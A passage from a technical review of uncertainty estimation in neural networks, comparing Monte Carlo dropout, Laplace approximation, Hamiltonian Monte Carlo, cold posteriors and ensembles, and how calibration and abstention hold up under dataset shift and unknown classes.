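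The fixed-spread problem also appears outside toy examples, on tabular data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein et al., 2026) compares dropout with deep ensembles and with the weight-sharing BatchEnsemble. On ordinary test data from a California dataset, the epistemic variance was 0.013 for dropout and 0.001 for both kinds of ensemble. On a diabetes dataset it was 0.027 for dropout, about half of its total uncertainty, and at most 0.001 for the others. This gap does not prove that dropout is wrong, because ensembles may well underestimate epistemic variance. But on the California data all three methods overstated their total uncertainty, and dropout's extra spread could only make that worse. Across all their tasks, Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble clearly outperformed dropout, although the three methods tied on most measures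 on the diabetes data.

Applied researchers are often more favourable to Monte Carlo dropout. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image networks, recommends it as scalable and robust. The paper cites work on predicting soil properties in which dropout gave wider and more reliable intervals on unfamiliar data than alternatives such as the bootstrap.

Monte Carlo dropout also remains in use because it is convenient. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that can add dropout, among many other methods, to an existing network. In the paper's test of selective prediction on ImageNet, a single ordinary network was highly competitive with the uncertainty methods.

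## Closer approximations to the Bayesian posterior

On small regression problems, mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout missed uncertainty that the exact posterior had, so a better approximation would have fixed those failures. But the posterior depends on the network's architecture and prior. If those cause the failure, a closer approximation won't help and could do harm. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of an image network, so researchers have approximated it as closely as they could and checked which problems remained.

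### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns a network that someone has already trained into a Gaussian distribution over weights.

1. Use the trained weights as the mean, μ. Training with weight decay looks for the weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, so μ lies roughly at a peak.
2. Measure the curvature of the negative log posterior at μ. The result is a matrix H that describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction.
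3. Use H⁻¹ as the covariance. Steep directions get little variance and flat ones get a lot.
4. Average the predictions over this Gaussian, either by drawing weights or with a formula.

The method approximates the log posterior near its peak with a parabola, which makes the approximate posterior Gaussian. For a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, so users simplify it. Gillis and Trappenberg consider last-layer versions, which treat only the final layer's weights as uncertain, the most practical.

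Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that even a last-layer version corrects one fault of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. An input multiplied by a larger and larger number δ eventually stays in one region. There the logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, grows linearly with δ, so an ordinary network's confidence approaches 100%.

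With two classes and a Gaussian over the weights, the averaged probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where σ is the logistic function, m is the mean of the logit and s its standard deviation. Far from the data, m and s both grow in proportion to δ, so the fraction approaches a constant. If m = s there, confidence levels off at 83%. Each draw of the weights is still almost certain, but about 84% of the draws choose one class and 16% the other.

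The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but that limit may still be high. If m = 4s, it is 99.8%. A larger prior variance lowers confidence far from the training data, but also near it. The theorem also concerns inputs scaled towards infinity, whereas a pixel has a maximum brightness, and a US tank in sun is not far from the training photographs in this sense. The formula has the practical advantage that it never changes the sign of the logit, so the network keeps all its answers and only its confidence changes.

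### Sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior without assuming that it has any particular shape. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a frictionless landscape whose height is the negative log posterior, so probable weights lie in the valleys.

1. Give the particle a random push.
2. Simulate its slide in many small steps. Each step needs the slope of the landscape, which takes a pass through the whole training set.
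3. Compare the particle's total energy before and after. A perfect simulation would conserve it. If the energy has risen by ΔE, accept the new position with probability exp(−ΔE), and otherwise return to the old one.
4. Record the weights and push again.

In the long run, the fraction of recorded weights in each region matches that region's posterior probability. Sampling doesn't require knowing p(D), because p(D) only shifts the log posterior by a constant and leaves its slopes unchanged.

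Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied this method to modern networks. Their main test used a 20-layer image network and 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10. Each draw from the posterior took about 70,000 steps, or roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains from different starting points and kept 240 draws from each. The whole computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

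The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on corrupted ones, which have added noise, blur or similar damage. Agreement is the share of images on which a method picks the same class as HMC. For HMC, agreement is between one chain and the other two. SGLD, a sampler that needs less computation, estimates slopes from small batches of data and skips the accept-or-reject step.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Agreement, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
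|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble (50) | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% |

On ordinary photographs, HMC was both the closest approximation to the posterior and the most accurate method. The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than the variational method did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging well. On corrupted photographs, HMC did no better than a single network, and every averaging method that used less compute beat it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

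The HMC draws are an imperfect reference. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard convergence test, but some of the weights clearly failed it. HMC was also only slightly better than the ensemble at using low confidence to recognise images from another dataset. It assigned lower confidence to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble and 99% for a method designed for the task.

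### Weights that the data never constrain

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) attribute much of HMC's collapse to the black borders of handwritten digit images. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are zero in every training image. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The weight for an always-zero pixel never affects a training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior.

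Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1, 64 pixels were always zero in training, and a noisy test image sets each of them to 3 or −3. The extra input to a hidden unit has a standard deviation of √64 × 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 across draws of the weights. The same noise doesn't affect a MAP network, because weight decay has pushed the weights on those pixels to zero.

The argument extends to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. For example, if two pixels always have the same value, the data don't constrain the difference between their weights. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits along different directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images made HMC's predictions much worse but hardly affected the MAP network's. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, HMC and the MAP network were about equally robust.

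With a fully connected network, all the methods classified about 98% of clean digits correctly. Under heavy Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 70.6% for the MAP network, 62.5% for mean-field inference and 43.2% for HMC. Deep ensembles avoid HMC's larger drop in accuracy because they average approximate MAP solutions, and dropout avoids it because it starts from one such solution. Mean-field inference avoids it only in part. Because it treats weights as independent, it cannot represent a difference between two weights that the data leave unconstrained, but it can still keep the full prior spread on a single unused weight.

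### Whether the sampled networks disagree

A learner that may abstain doesn't need to classify noisy digits correctly if its members disagree about them, and a small example suggests that they would. Let the logit for class A be −2 + max(0, uc), where c is a pixel that was always zero in training and u is its weight, with a standard normal prior. When c = 0, every draw gives A a probability of 0.12. When c = 10, the draws with negative u are unaffected, and most of the others switch to A. The average logit is no longer reliable, because it rises from −2 to about +2, which favors A, although only 42% of the draws do. But the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the draws, rises from 0 to about 0.58 bits, so a learner with a disagreement threshold would abstain on this input.

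For deeper networks, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that if a formerly zero pixel takes a large enough value, the class a draw predicts generally depends only on that draw's weights and not on the rest of the image. The weights attached to that pixel follow the prior, so they vary from draw to draw, and the predicted classes should vary too.

They did not measure the disagreement, but there is indirect evidence for it. When Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to handwritten digits, individual HMC draws were right about 20% of the time. In the similar experiment above, the average over draws was right 43% of the time, and averaging can raise accuracy only if the draws differ.

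At high levels of corruption, however, HMC's log-likelihood and calibration on CIFAR-10 were much worse than a deep ensemble's. For two kinds of corruption at the highest level, they were worse than a single MAP network's. Separate HMC chains also chose the same class on 86% of corrupted photographs, although only about 71% of their answers were right, so they agreed on a wrong class on at least 15%. The draws within each chain may still have disagreed, since two averages over 240 draws can match even when the draws do not. Neither paper reports how many errors would remain after abstention, which would settle the matter.

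Abstaining on all the noisy digits would avoid the errors but also lose many correct answers. The MAP network classified 71% of these digits correctly, and many corrupted images are easy for a person to recognise.

### Directions that a KWIK learner has not seen

A KWIK learner for linear rules also abstains when an input has a component in a direction its data have not covered. In the road example, its data showed that [1,1,1] costs 3 and [1,0,0] costs 1. A Bayesian linear model with a standard normal prior on each weight behaves much the same way. It predicts 2 for [0,1,1], with a standard deviation of 0, and 1 for [0,0,1], with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the model abstains whenever the standard deviation exceeds a threshold, any threshold below 0.71 reproduces the KWIK learner's decisions.

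In such a linear model, if the prior is centred on zero, a new direction increases the uncertainty but does not change the average prediction. The damage in neural networks comes from the nonlinearity. In the example with the pixel c, max(0, uc) lets positive disturbances through and blocks negative ones, so they do not cancel.

With d features and no noise, the KWIK learner also abstains at most d times, because each abstention brings a label for a direction that its earlier inputs did not span. Unlike the Bayesian model's 0.71, its abstentions do not depend on a prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01 on each weight, that figure would be 0.007, and the Bayesian model would answer instead of abstaining.

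The tank photographs show how much this matters. Let t be +1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for an American one, and let b be +1 for sun and −1 for cloud. Suppose the logit for "Soviet" is w₁t + w₂b, with a standard normal prior on both weights. Since t = b in every training photograph, the data constrain only w₁ + w₂. For a US tank in sun, the logit is w₂ − w₁, which keeps its prior spread around zero, so half the posterior draws give "Soviet" and half give "US". By contrast, all members of an ensemble trained with weight decay end up with w₁ = w₂ and give "Soviet" a probability of exactly 0.5 for this photograph, so their entropy is high but their disagreement is zero.

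Now suppose brightness is a signal ten times as strong, so that the logit is w₁t + 10w₂b, and the training data fix w₁ + 10w₂ at 5. The prior favours small weights, so it favours explaining the data by brightness. For the US tank in sun, the logit has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and 99% of the draws give "Soviet", so even the exact posterior is confident in the wrong answer. A KWIK learner would return ⊥ in both versions, because the new input is not a multiple of any input in its data.

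Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, in which ten pixels revealed the label of every training digit but not of the test digits. With a convolutional network, HMC classified 64% of the test digits correctly, compared with 49% for a single network and 73% for a deep ensemble. With a fully connected network, HMC classified 91% correctly, compared with 89% for both the single network and the deep ensemble.

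Their remedy for noise is the EmpCov prior, which gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 33% to 58%, but did not help with the planted pixels. Because EmpCov assumes that the unseen directions don't matter, it also suppresses the disagreement about them that a model could use to decide when to abstain. Anchored ensembles should preserve this disagreement, because the data don't pull a member's unused weights away from that member's own draw from the prior.

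### Cold posteriors

The prior came under suspicion for another reason when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that a carefully sampled posterior predicted worse than one ordinary network. They got much better predictions from a "cold" posterior,

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T), with T < 1.

The ordinary posterior has temperature T = 1. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting the prior and every training example ten times, which makes the distribution narrower. Nothing in Bayes' rule justifies this if the model and prior are right.

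Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. When they reran the original code on CIFAR-10, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. They argue that the altered copies act like extra data, so a sharper posterior may be reasonable.

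This explanation is incomplete. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work by Nabarro and others in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. Some researchers instead blame the likelihood, because the standard datasets are cleaned and filtered. Others blame the usual Gaussian prior, which may favour implausible functions.

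Cheng and colleagues compared the effects of the prior and the approximation method. They trained networks on three image collections without augmentation, using four families of priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Changing the method made much more difference than changing the prior, which mattered little for any given method. Mean-field inference showed a pronounced cold-posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation's behaviour varied. Since HMC without augmentation showed little sign of the effect, the approximation probably causes much of it in methods that need less computation. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method and tuning the temperature before spending much effort on simple priors.

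That advice is about predictive performance and can conflict with abstention. Cooling multiplies the standard deviation of an unconstrained weight by √T, so T = 0.001 leaves about 3% of it. At that temperature, HMC became about as robust to noisy digits as an ordinary network, presumably because cooling removed most of the spread that would have led the model to abstain. Tuning the temperature on held-out images like the training images would not reveal this problem.

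### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Even exact inference with an uncooled posterior may not flag unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example with two hypotheses, g and h, that differ at every input. If g is true, a few observations in one region can rule out h, which leaves the model with no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even far from its data.

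An enumeration learner would do the same, and rightly, because the data can settle the answer even for an unfamiliar input. This confidence is dangerous only when realizability fails.

Whether a Bayesian model becomes uncertain away from its data therefore depends on its prior over functions, which follows from the architecture and the prior over weights. In a Gaussian process, the posterior variance at a new input is the prior variance there minus a reduction due to the training data. With the common RBF kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the reduction shrinks with distance from the data. After one noise-free observation at x = 0, with a prior variance and length scale of 1, the posterior variance is 1 − exp(−x²), which is 0.63 at x = 1 and almost 1 at x = 3. By contrast, for the model f(x) = wx, one noise-free observation at x = 1 fixes w, so the posterior variance is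 zero even at x = 1,000.

Infinitely wide ReLU networks are also Gaussian processes, but their prior variance changes with the input and their kernel does not measure distance. D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posteriors of these networks and found that uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. In one test on handwritten digits, a picture of clothing had lower uncertainty than an ordinary test digit. HMC on finite-width networks gave similar patterns on small problems, as *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) had also reported. Better sampling would not remove this behaviour, because the exact posterior already shows it.

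A different prior would make the posterior uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, but it may reduce accuracy. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel lowered the test error from 0.029 to 0.014 because it builds in the assumption that the pattern continues. The same assumption kept its predictions confident far outside the data. The RBF kernel's predictions became uncertain there, which is needed to detect unfamiliar inputs.

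Some methods try to specify the prior over functions directly, for instance by choosing the weight prior so that the network behaves like a given Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods enforce the chosen behaviour only on a set of inputs selected in advance, so the user must anticipate which unfamiliar inputs will matter. These obstacles remain in the 2026 literature. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the choice of prior as still "under-examined" and continue to treat the 2021 HMC runs as the reference posterior. Cheng and colleagues varied only simple priors over weights, so their finding that priors matter little does not extend to priors designed to control how a network behaves away from its data.

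## Measured abstention and calibration when the data shift

When an ensemble of image networks trained on clear-weather images is given foggy ones, its members may disagree or confidently agree on wrong answers. The outcome depends on the architecture, the prior and the course of training, and nobody can work it out in advance for an image network. Researchers therefore train networks on one kind of data, test them on another, and measure how their uncertainty changes.

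### Calibration, ranking and fixed thresholds

Such tests measure several things that do not always go together:

- Calibration: does the model's stated confidence still match its accuracy?
- Ranking: are the wrong predictions still the most uncertain ones?
- Performance at a fixed threshold: what coverage and selective risk result if nobody adjusts the threshold after the shift?

Suppose a classifier outputs only two confidence levels, 95% and 60%, and abstains when its confidence is below 90%. The table shows its predictions for 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 photographs in each of two kinds of fog.

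| Photographs | Predictions at 95% confidence | Predictions at 60% confidence | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800, of which 760 right | 200, of which 120 right | 80% | 5% |
| Fog that lowers confidence | 400, of which 380 right | 600, of which 360 right | 40% | 5% |
| Fog that leaves confidence unchanged | 800, of which 560 right | 200, of which 60 right | 80% | 30% |

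In the fog that lowers confidence, the model stays calibrated. It answers half as many photographs and errs at the same rate, which is how abstention should work. In the other fog, 30% of its answers are wrong. Its confidence ranking is still somewhat informative there, since 70% of its confident predictions are right, compared with 30% of its doubtful ones. This improves the model's score on a benchmark that tries every possible threshold. But a user who set the threshold on clear photographs still gets the 30% error rate, and would need labelled photographs of fog to choose a better threshold.

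### Corrupted photographs

The usual starting point is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google, 2019), which compares single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, several variants that need less computation, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a number T, chosen to best match confidence to accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

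For the image tests, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error. This is the average difference between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. The error is zero for the clear photographs and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.26 for the fog that leaves confidence unchanged.

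The table gives the quartiles of this error over all 80 corruptions. A quarter of the corruptions produced an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
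| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the corruption grew stronger. Ensembles were the best calibrated under the strongest corruption, but at the lower quartile dropout was slightly better on both collections. Choosing a method by its calibration on clean or lightly corrupted images could therefore easily have led to the wrong choice. Temperature scaling is the clearest example, because it works well on images like those used to fit T, but T stays the same when later images are more blurred.

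Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated at medium and high intensities of shift, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. Most of that advantage came from the first five members. Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with equally accurate single networks and found no such advantage in error rates.

Results were more mixed on other data. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change in 37 million records of online advertisements by replacing category labels at random. Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout did better once more than 60% of the labels were random. On calibration error alone, the ensembles ranked in the middle, and temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than the unmodified network. On handwritten digits, mean-field inference was the least accurate method on ordinary test images but the most accurate by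 a wide margin on strongly rotated or displaced ones. That order did not hold on any larger dataset, so results on digits are a poor guide to how the methods compare on larger datasets.

### Changes of scanner, hospital and place

Artificial blur may not resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore collected eight tasks with natural shifts and trained 420 models on them. Four of the tasks are medical. In one, a model grades diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs that differ from its training images in equipment, population and mix of disease severity. The other medical tasks involve chest X-rays, mammograms and stained tissue. The shifts in the non-medical tasks include new locations and a change from photographs to other kinds of image.

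Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles by drawing three trained models at random. These ensembles were better calibrated than their members on both familiar and shifted images, whichever calibration method was used. They also cite a 2023 study of Bayesian networks by Seligmann and colleagues, in which ensembling improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian method did. The main finding from 2019 therefore holds for real shifts and newer architectures. Starting from a large pretrained model also helped, and ensembles of such models had the best calibration.

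Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while applying it to the average gave better calibration on familiar ones. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence. Where members disagree, their average is less confident than most of them, yet the ensemble is right more often than they are, so an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident on familiar data. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, found this underconfidence in ensembles that forecast El Niño. When the data shift, accuracy drops, and the ensemble's lower confidence partly compensates, unless scaling the average has already raised it.

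A second finding also suggests that much of the improvement in calibration under shift comes from lower confidence on all images. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to set the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary images. Single networks became better calibrated under shift but often worse calibrated on familiar images, presumably because the textures lowered their confidence on all images. For ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration on shifted retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and worsened it even more on familiar images. A method that identified which images had shifted would not have to sacrifice calibration on familiar ones.

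Lowering a model's confidence on every image does little to improve abstention. Suppose a user sets the confidence threshold so that a two-class model answers 80% of familiar images. Temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so when the threshold is reset to keep the 80% rate, the model answers exactly the same images as before, both familiar and shifted. With more classes, the order can change slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that, on unshifted photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the quality of abstention almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved abstention the most, because averaging several networks ranks the images differently.

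### Distance from a perfect ranking

That study measures ranking against an oracle that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is a and its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is c, then the oracle's accuracy on the inputs it accepts is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c otherwise. The selective-classification gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the model's at the same coverage. In the fog example, the model is right on 88% of all the clear photographs. At 80% coverage, it is right on 95% of those it answers and the oracle would make no errors, so the gap is 5 percentage points.

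The study proves that the gap is at most the sum of three terms: the randomness of the labels among the inputs the model answers, the model's shortfall from the best possible predictor on those inputs, and the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong inputs to answer. A finite test set, imperfect training and dataset shift can each add to the gap.

The study tested the effect of shift using artificial data, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images whose test set comes from a different hospital than its training set. As the shift grew stronger, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below the oracle. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* concludes that under shift, abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and models become confidently wrong.

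The widening gap is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. In the fog that lowers confidence, the model is right on 74% of all photographs. To reach 80% coverage, it must also answer 400 of the doubtful photographs, which brings its accuracy to 620 out of 800, or 77.5%. The oracle would reach 0.74/0.80, or 92.5%, so the gap is 15 points. In the fog that leaves confidence unchanged, the model gets 70% of its answers right and the oracle 77.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap is twice as large for the model that abstains properly, although its selective risk at the original threshold is 5% and the other model's is 30%. This happens because the comparison makes both models answer the same share of photographs, including many that the first would abstain on at its original threshold.

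A second study of Camelyon17, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), compares ensembles with their alternatives. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* uses 50 lymph node slides from five Dutch medical centres. The team trained on small tiles cut from the slides of three centres that use the same make of scanner. The test sets were 109,060 further tiles from those centres and 255,958 tiles from the other two, which use different scanners. For each method, the team rejected tiles in order of epistemic uncertainty and averaged the accuracy on the remaining tiles over all rejection rates. The table gives this average with mutual information as the measure of uncertainty.

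| Method | Familiar hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Packed ensemble | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Masked ensemble | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Mean-field variational | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.4% | 95.1% |

Packed and masked ensembles, like BatchEnsemble, use fewer resources than a deep ensemble by fitting several members into one network. All three did about as well as the deep ensemble on familiar hospitals and better on unfamiliar ones, where the deep ensemble's average error rose by about 60%, from 2.6% to 4.2%, and it also did worse than mean-field inference. The difference is larger than the variation between the deep ensemble's ten training runs, which was about 0.4 points. Dropout's apparent improvement means little, because its results on familiar hospitals varied enormously from run to run.

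This is a reason not to assume that the 2019 order of methods holds generally, though the study was not designed to rank them. Its average also combines accuracy with how well uncertainty ranks the predictions, so a fall could come from either. The networks trained on heavily altered copies of the tiles, which may have prepared them for other scanners and kept the losses small. Because the researchers evaluated every rejection rate, the table does not show how a threshold set at the first three hospitals would have performed at the other two.

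Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in how to turn the members' predictions into a score. One option is to treat the predictions as equally weighted draws from a distribution, as in mutual information. The other is to keep only the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, and treat every value in between as possible. With two classes, the width of this interval is a natural score. If four networks give "tumour" probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, the width is 0.98.

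The choice of score made little difference on the tumour images. Averaged over the six methods, the best of the six scores reached 96.8% at the other hospitals and the worst reached 96.1%. The worst score was the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the interval allows. An interval from 0.01 to 0.51 and one from 0.01 to 0.99 both have a maximum entropy of 1 bit, at 0.5, and a minimum of 0.08 bits, so both score 0.92 even though the members are much further apart in the second.

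The choice of formula mattered more when the task was to tell corrupted photographs of ships from clean ones. A random corrupted photograph scored higher than a random clean one 79% of the time with the entropy difference, 83% with mutual information and 86% with the best set-based score. The trained networks were the same in each case, so how well disagreement detects fog or frost depends partly on the formula.

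### El Niño forecasts in a warming climate

Some of the best evidence for ensemble disagreement comes from McAfee and Barnes, who used networks to forecast El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña, its cold counterpart. The data came from climate model simulations, so the networks could be tested on a future climate. Each network received three months of sea-surface temperatures, ocean heat and wind stress, and forecast which of four states, from La Niña to El Niño, the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months.

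The study used three ensembles of 100 networks, trained on the simulated years 1850 to 1949, 1850 to 2024 and 1850 to 2098 respectively. Only the third ensemble's training data included the later warming. The test used separate simulations of the whole period. McAfee and Barnes subtracted the Pacific's average warming from the inputs, leaving a change in how strongly temperatures, heat and winds vary around their averages.

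Forecasts began to worsen in the early to mid-21st century. Disagreement, measured by the variance of the members' probabilities, started to rise around 2040 and increased along with the error. Both rose more in the two ensembles that had not trained on the future climate. That comparison is the strongest part of the study because all three ensembles forecast the same months, so the extra disagreement must have come from missing training data rather than from harder months.

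The members' own uncertainty gave no such warning. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, their average entropy fell slightly while the forecasts got worse. Abe and colleagues, by contrast, had found that disagreement on photographs rose under shift only in step with the members' own uncertainty. The noise in the forecasting problem may explain the difference. Even in the familiar climate, the ensembles' two-year forecasts were right as little as 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the members' entropy had little room to rise. On photographs, total entropy often catches errors better than disagreement does, but someone who watched only the members' entropy here would have missed the shift.

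These results are averages over many forecasts, and the pattern is less clear when the forecasts are split into groups. Disagreement rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific was in at the start, while forecasts that began in La Niña deteriorated most. Disagreement also grew most for the shortest forecasts, but error grew proportionally more at some longer ranges, between five and ten months. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement indicates a harmful shift but does not predict how large the errors will be. An ensemble that abstained whenever disagreement passed a fixed threshold would abstain more often as the climate changed, though not necessarily on its worst forecasts.

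### Inputs of unknown classes

If an input belongs to none of the classes a model knows, the model can avoid a wrong answer only by abstaining. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, most methods trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown letters. In the tests on news articles, only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on articles from unfamiliar newsgroups than on articles from familiar ones.

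One of their experiments comes close to measuring selective risk at a fixed confidence threshold. Classifiers learned to recognise DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria with about 80% accuracy, and were then tested on a mixture of those ten classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. An ensemble that answered only at or above that confidence would therefore have had a selective risk of more than 35%, compared with at most 10% for a calibrated model. The ensemble's exact risk depends on the proportion of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture, since every answer about one of them counts as an error.

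The newest broad comparison is the *probly* benchmark from November 2026, in which Hofman and colleagues ran the same tests on 23 methods. The table gives results for four of them. Selective prediction is the average accuracy over all rejection rates on ordinary test images. The other two columns show how often a random image of an unknown class had a higher epistemic score than a random image of a familiar class. Some of the unknown classes resemble the familiar ones, and others are very different.

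| Images | Method | Selective prediction | Similar unknown classes | Very different classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Single network | 92.7% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Deep ensemble | 93.5% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet | Credal wrapper | 93.0% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 99.3% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
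| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 99.7% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Credal wrapper | 99.7% | 91.8% | 95.2% |

The deep ensemble had the best selective prediction on ImageNet and tied for first on CIFAR-10. It also beat the single network at detecting unknown classes in all four comparisons. On ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes, however, it led by only 0.6 points, and a temperature-scaled single network did slightly better than the ensemble (78.8%). Dropout was usually no better than an ordinary network.

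The credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble and differs only in what it computes from their predictions. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the members' range of probabilities allows. This formula did worst on the tumour and ship images, but here it beat mutual information every time. No formula seems to be best everywhere, and Wang and colleagues advise stating the dataset and the score along with any claim that a method works.

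The ensembles' good results extend only partly to active learning, the third task in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 they did clearly better than a single network, but mostly because they were better classifiers to begin with. On tabular data, most methods failed to beat an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples.

With a fixed threshold, a model can answer many unknown images despite respectable detection figures. Suppose the scores of familiar and unknown images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the user sets the threshold so that the model answers 90% of familiar images. If an unknown image scores higher than a familiar one 82% of the time, as for the ImageNet ensemble on very different classes, the model will answer about half of the unknown images. It will answer 57% of them if the detection figure is 78.3%, and 14% if it is 95.2%, the best in the table.

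The effect on the error rate depends on how common unknown images are. Suppose they make up a tenth of the images, and the model errs on 2% of the familiar images it answers. Out of 1,000 images, it answers 810 familiar ones, with about 16 errors, and 50 unknown ones, all wrongly. Its selective risk is then nearly 8%, four times the rate the user saw when setting the threshold. With the best figure in the table, the risk would still be almost 4%. These numbers only illustrate the size of the problem, because real scores need not follow normal distributions.

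### Which shifts disagreement detects

Some shifts change the correct label without changing the inputs. If the US Army captured Soviet tanks and put them into service, the photographs would look the same as before, but the correct label would be different. McAfee and Barnes point out that disagreement cannot reveal such a change, and neither can any other score computed from the inputs alone. KWIK learning excludes such changes by assuming that the true rule is fixed.

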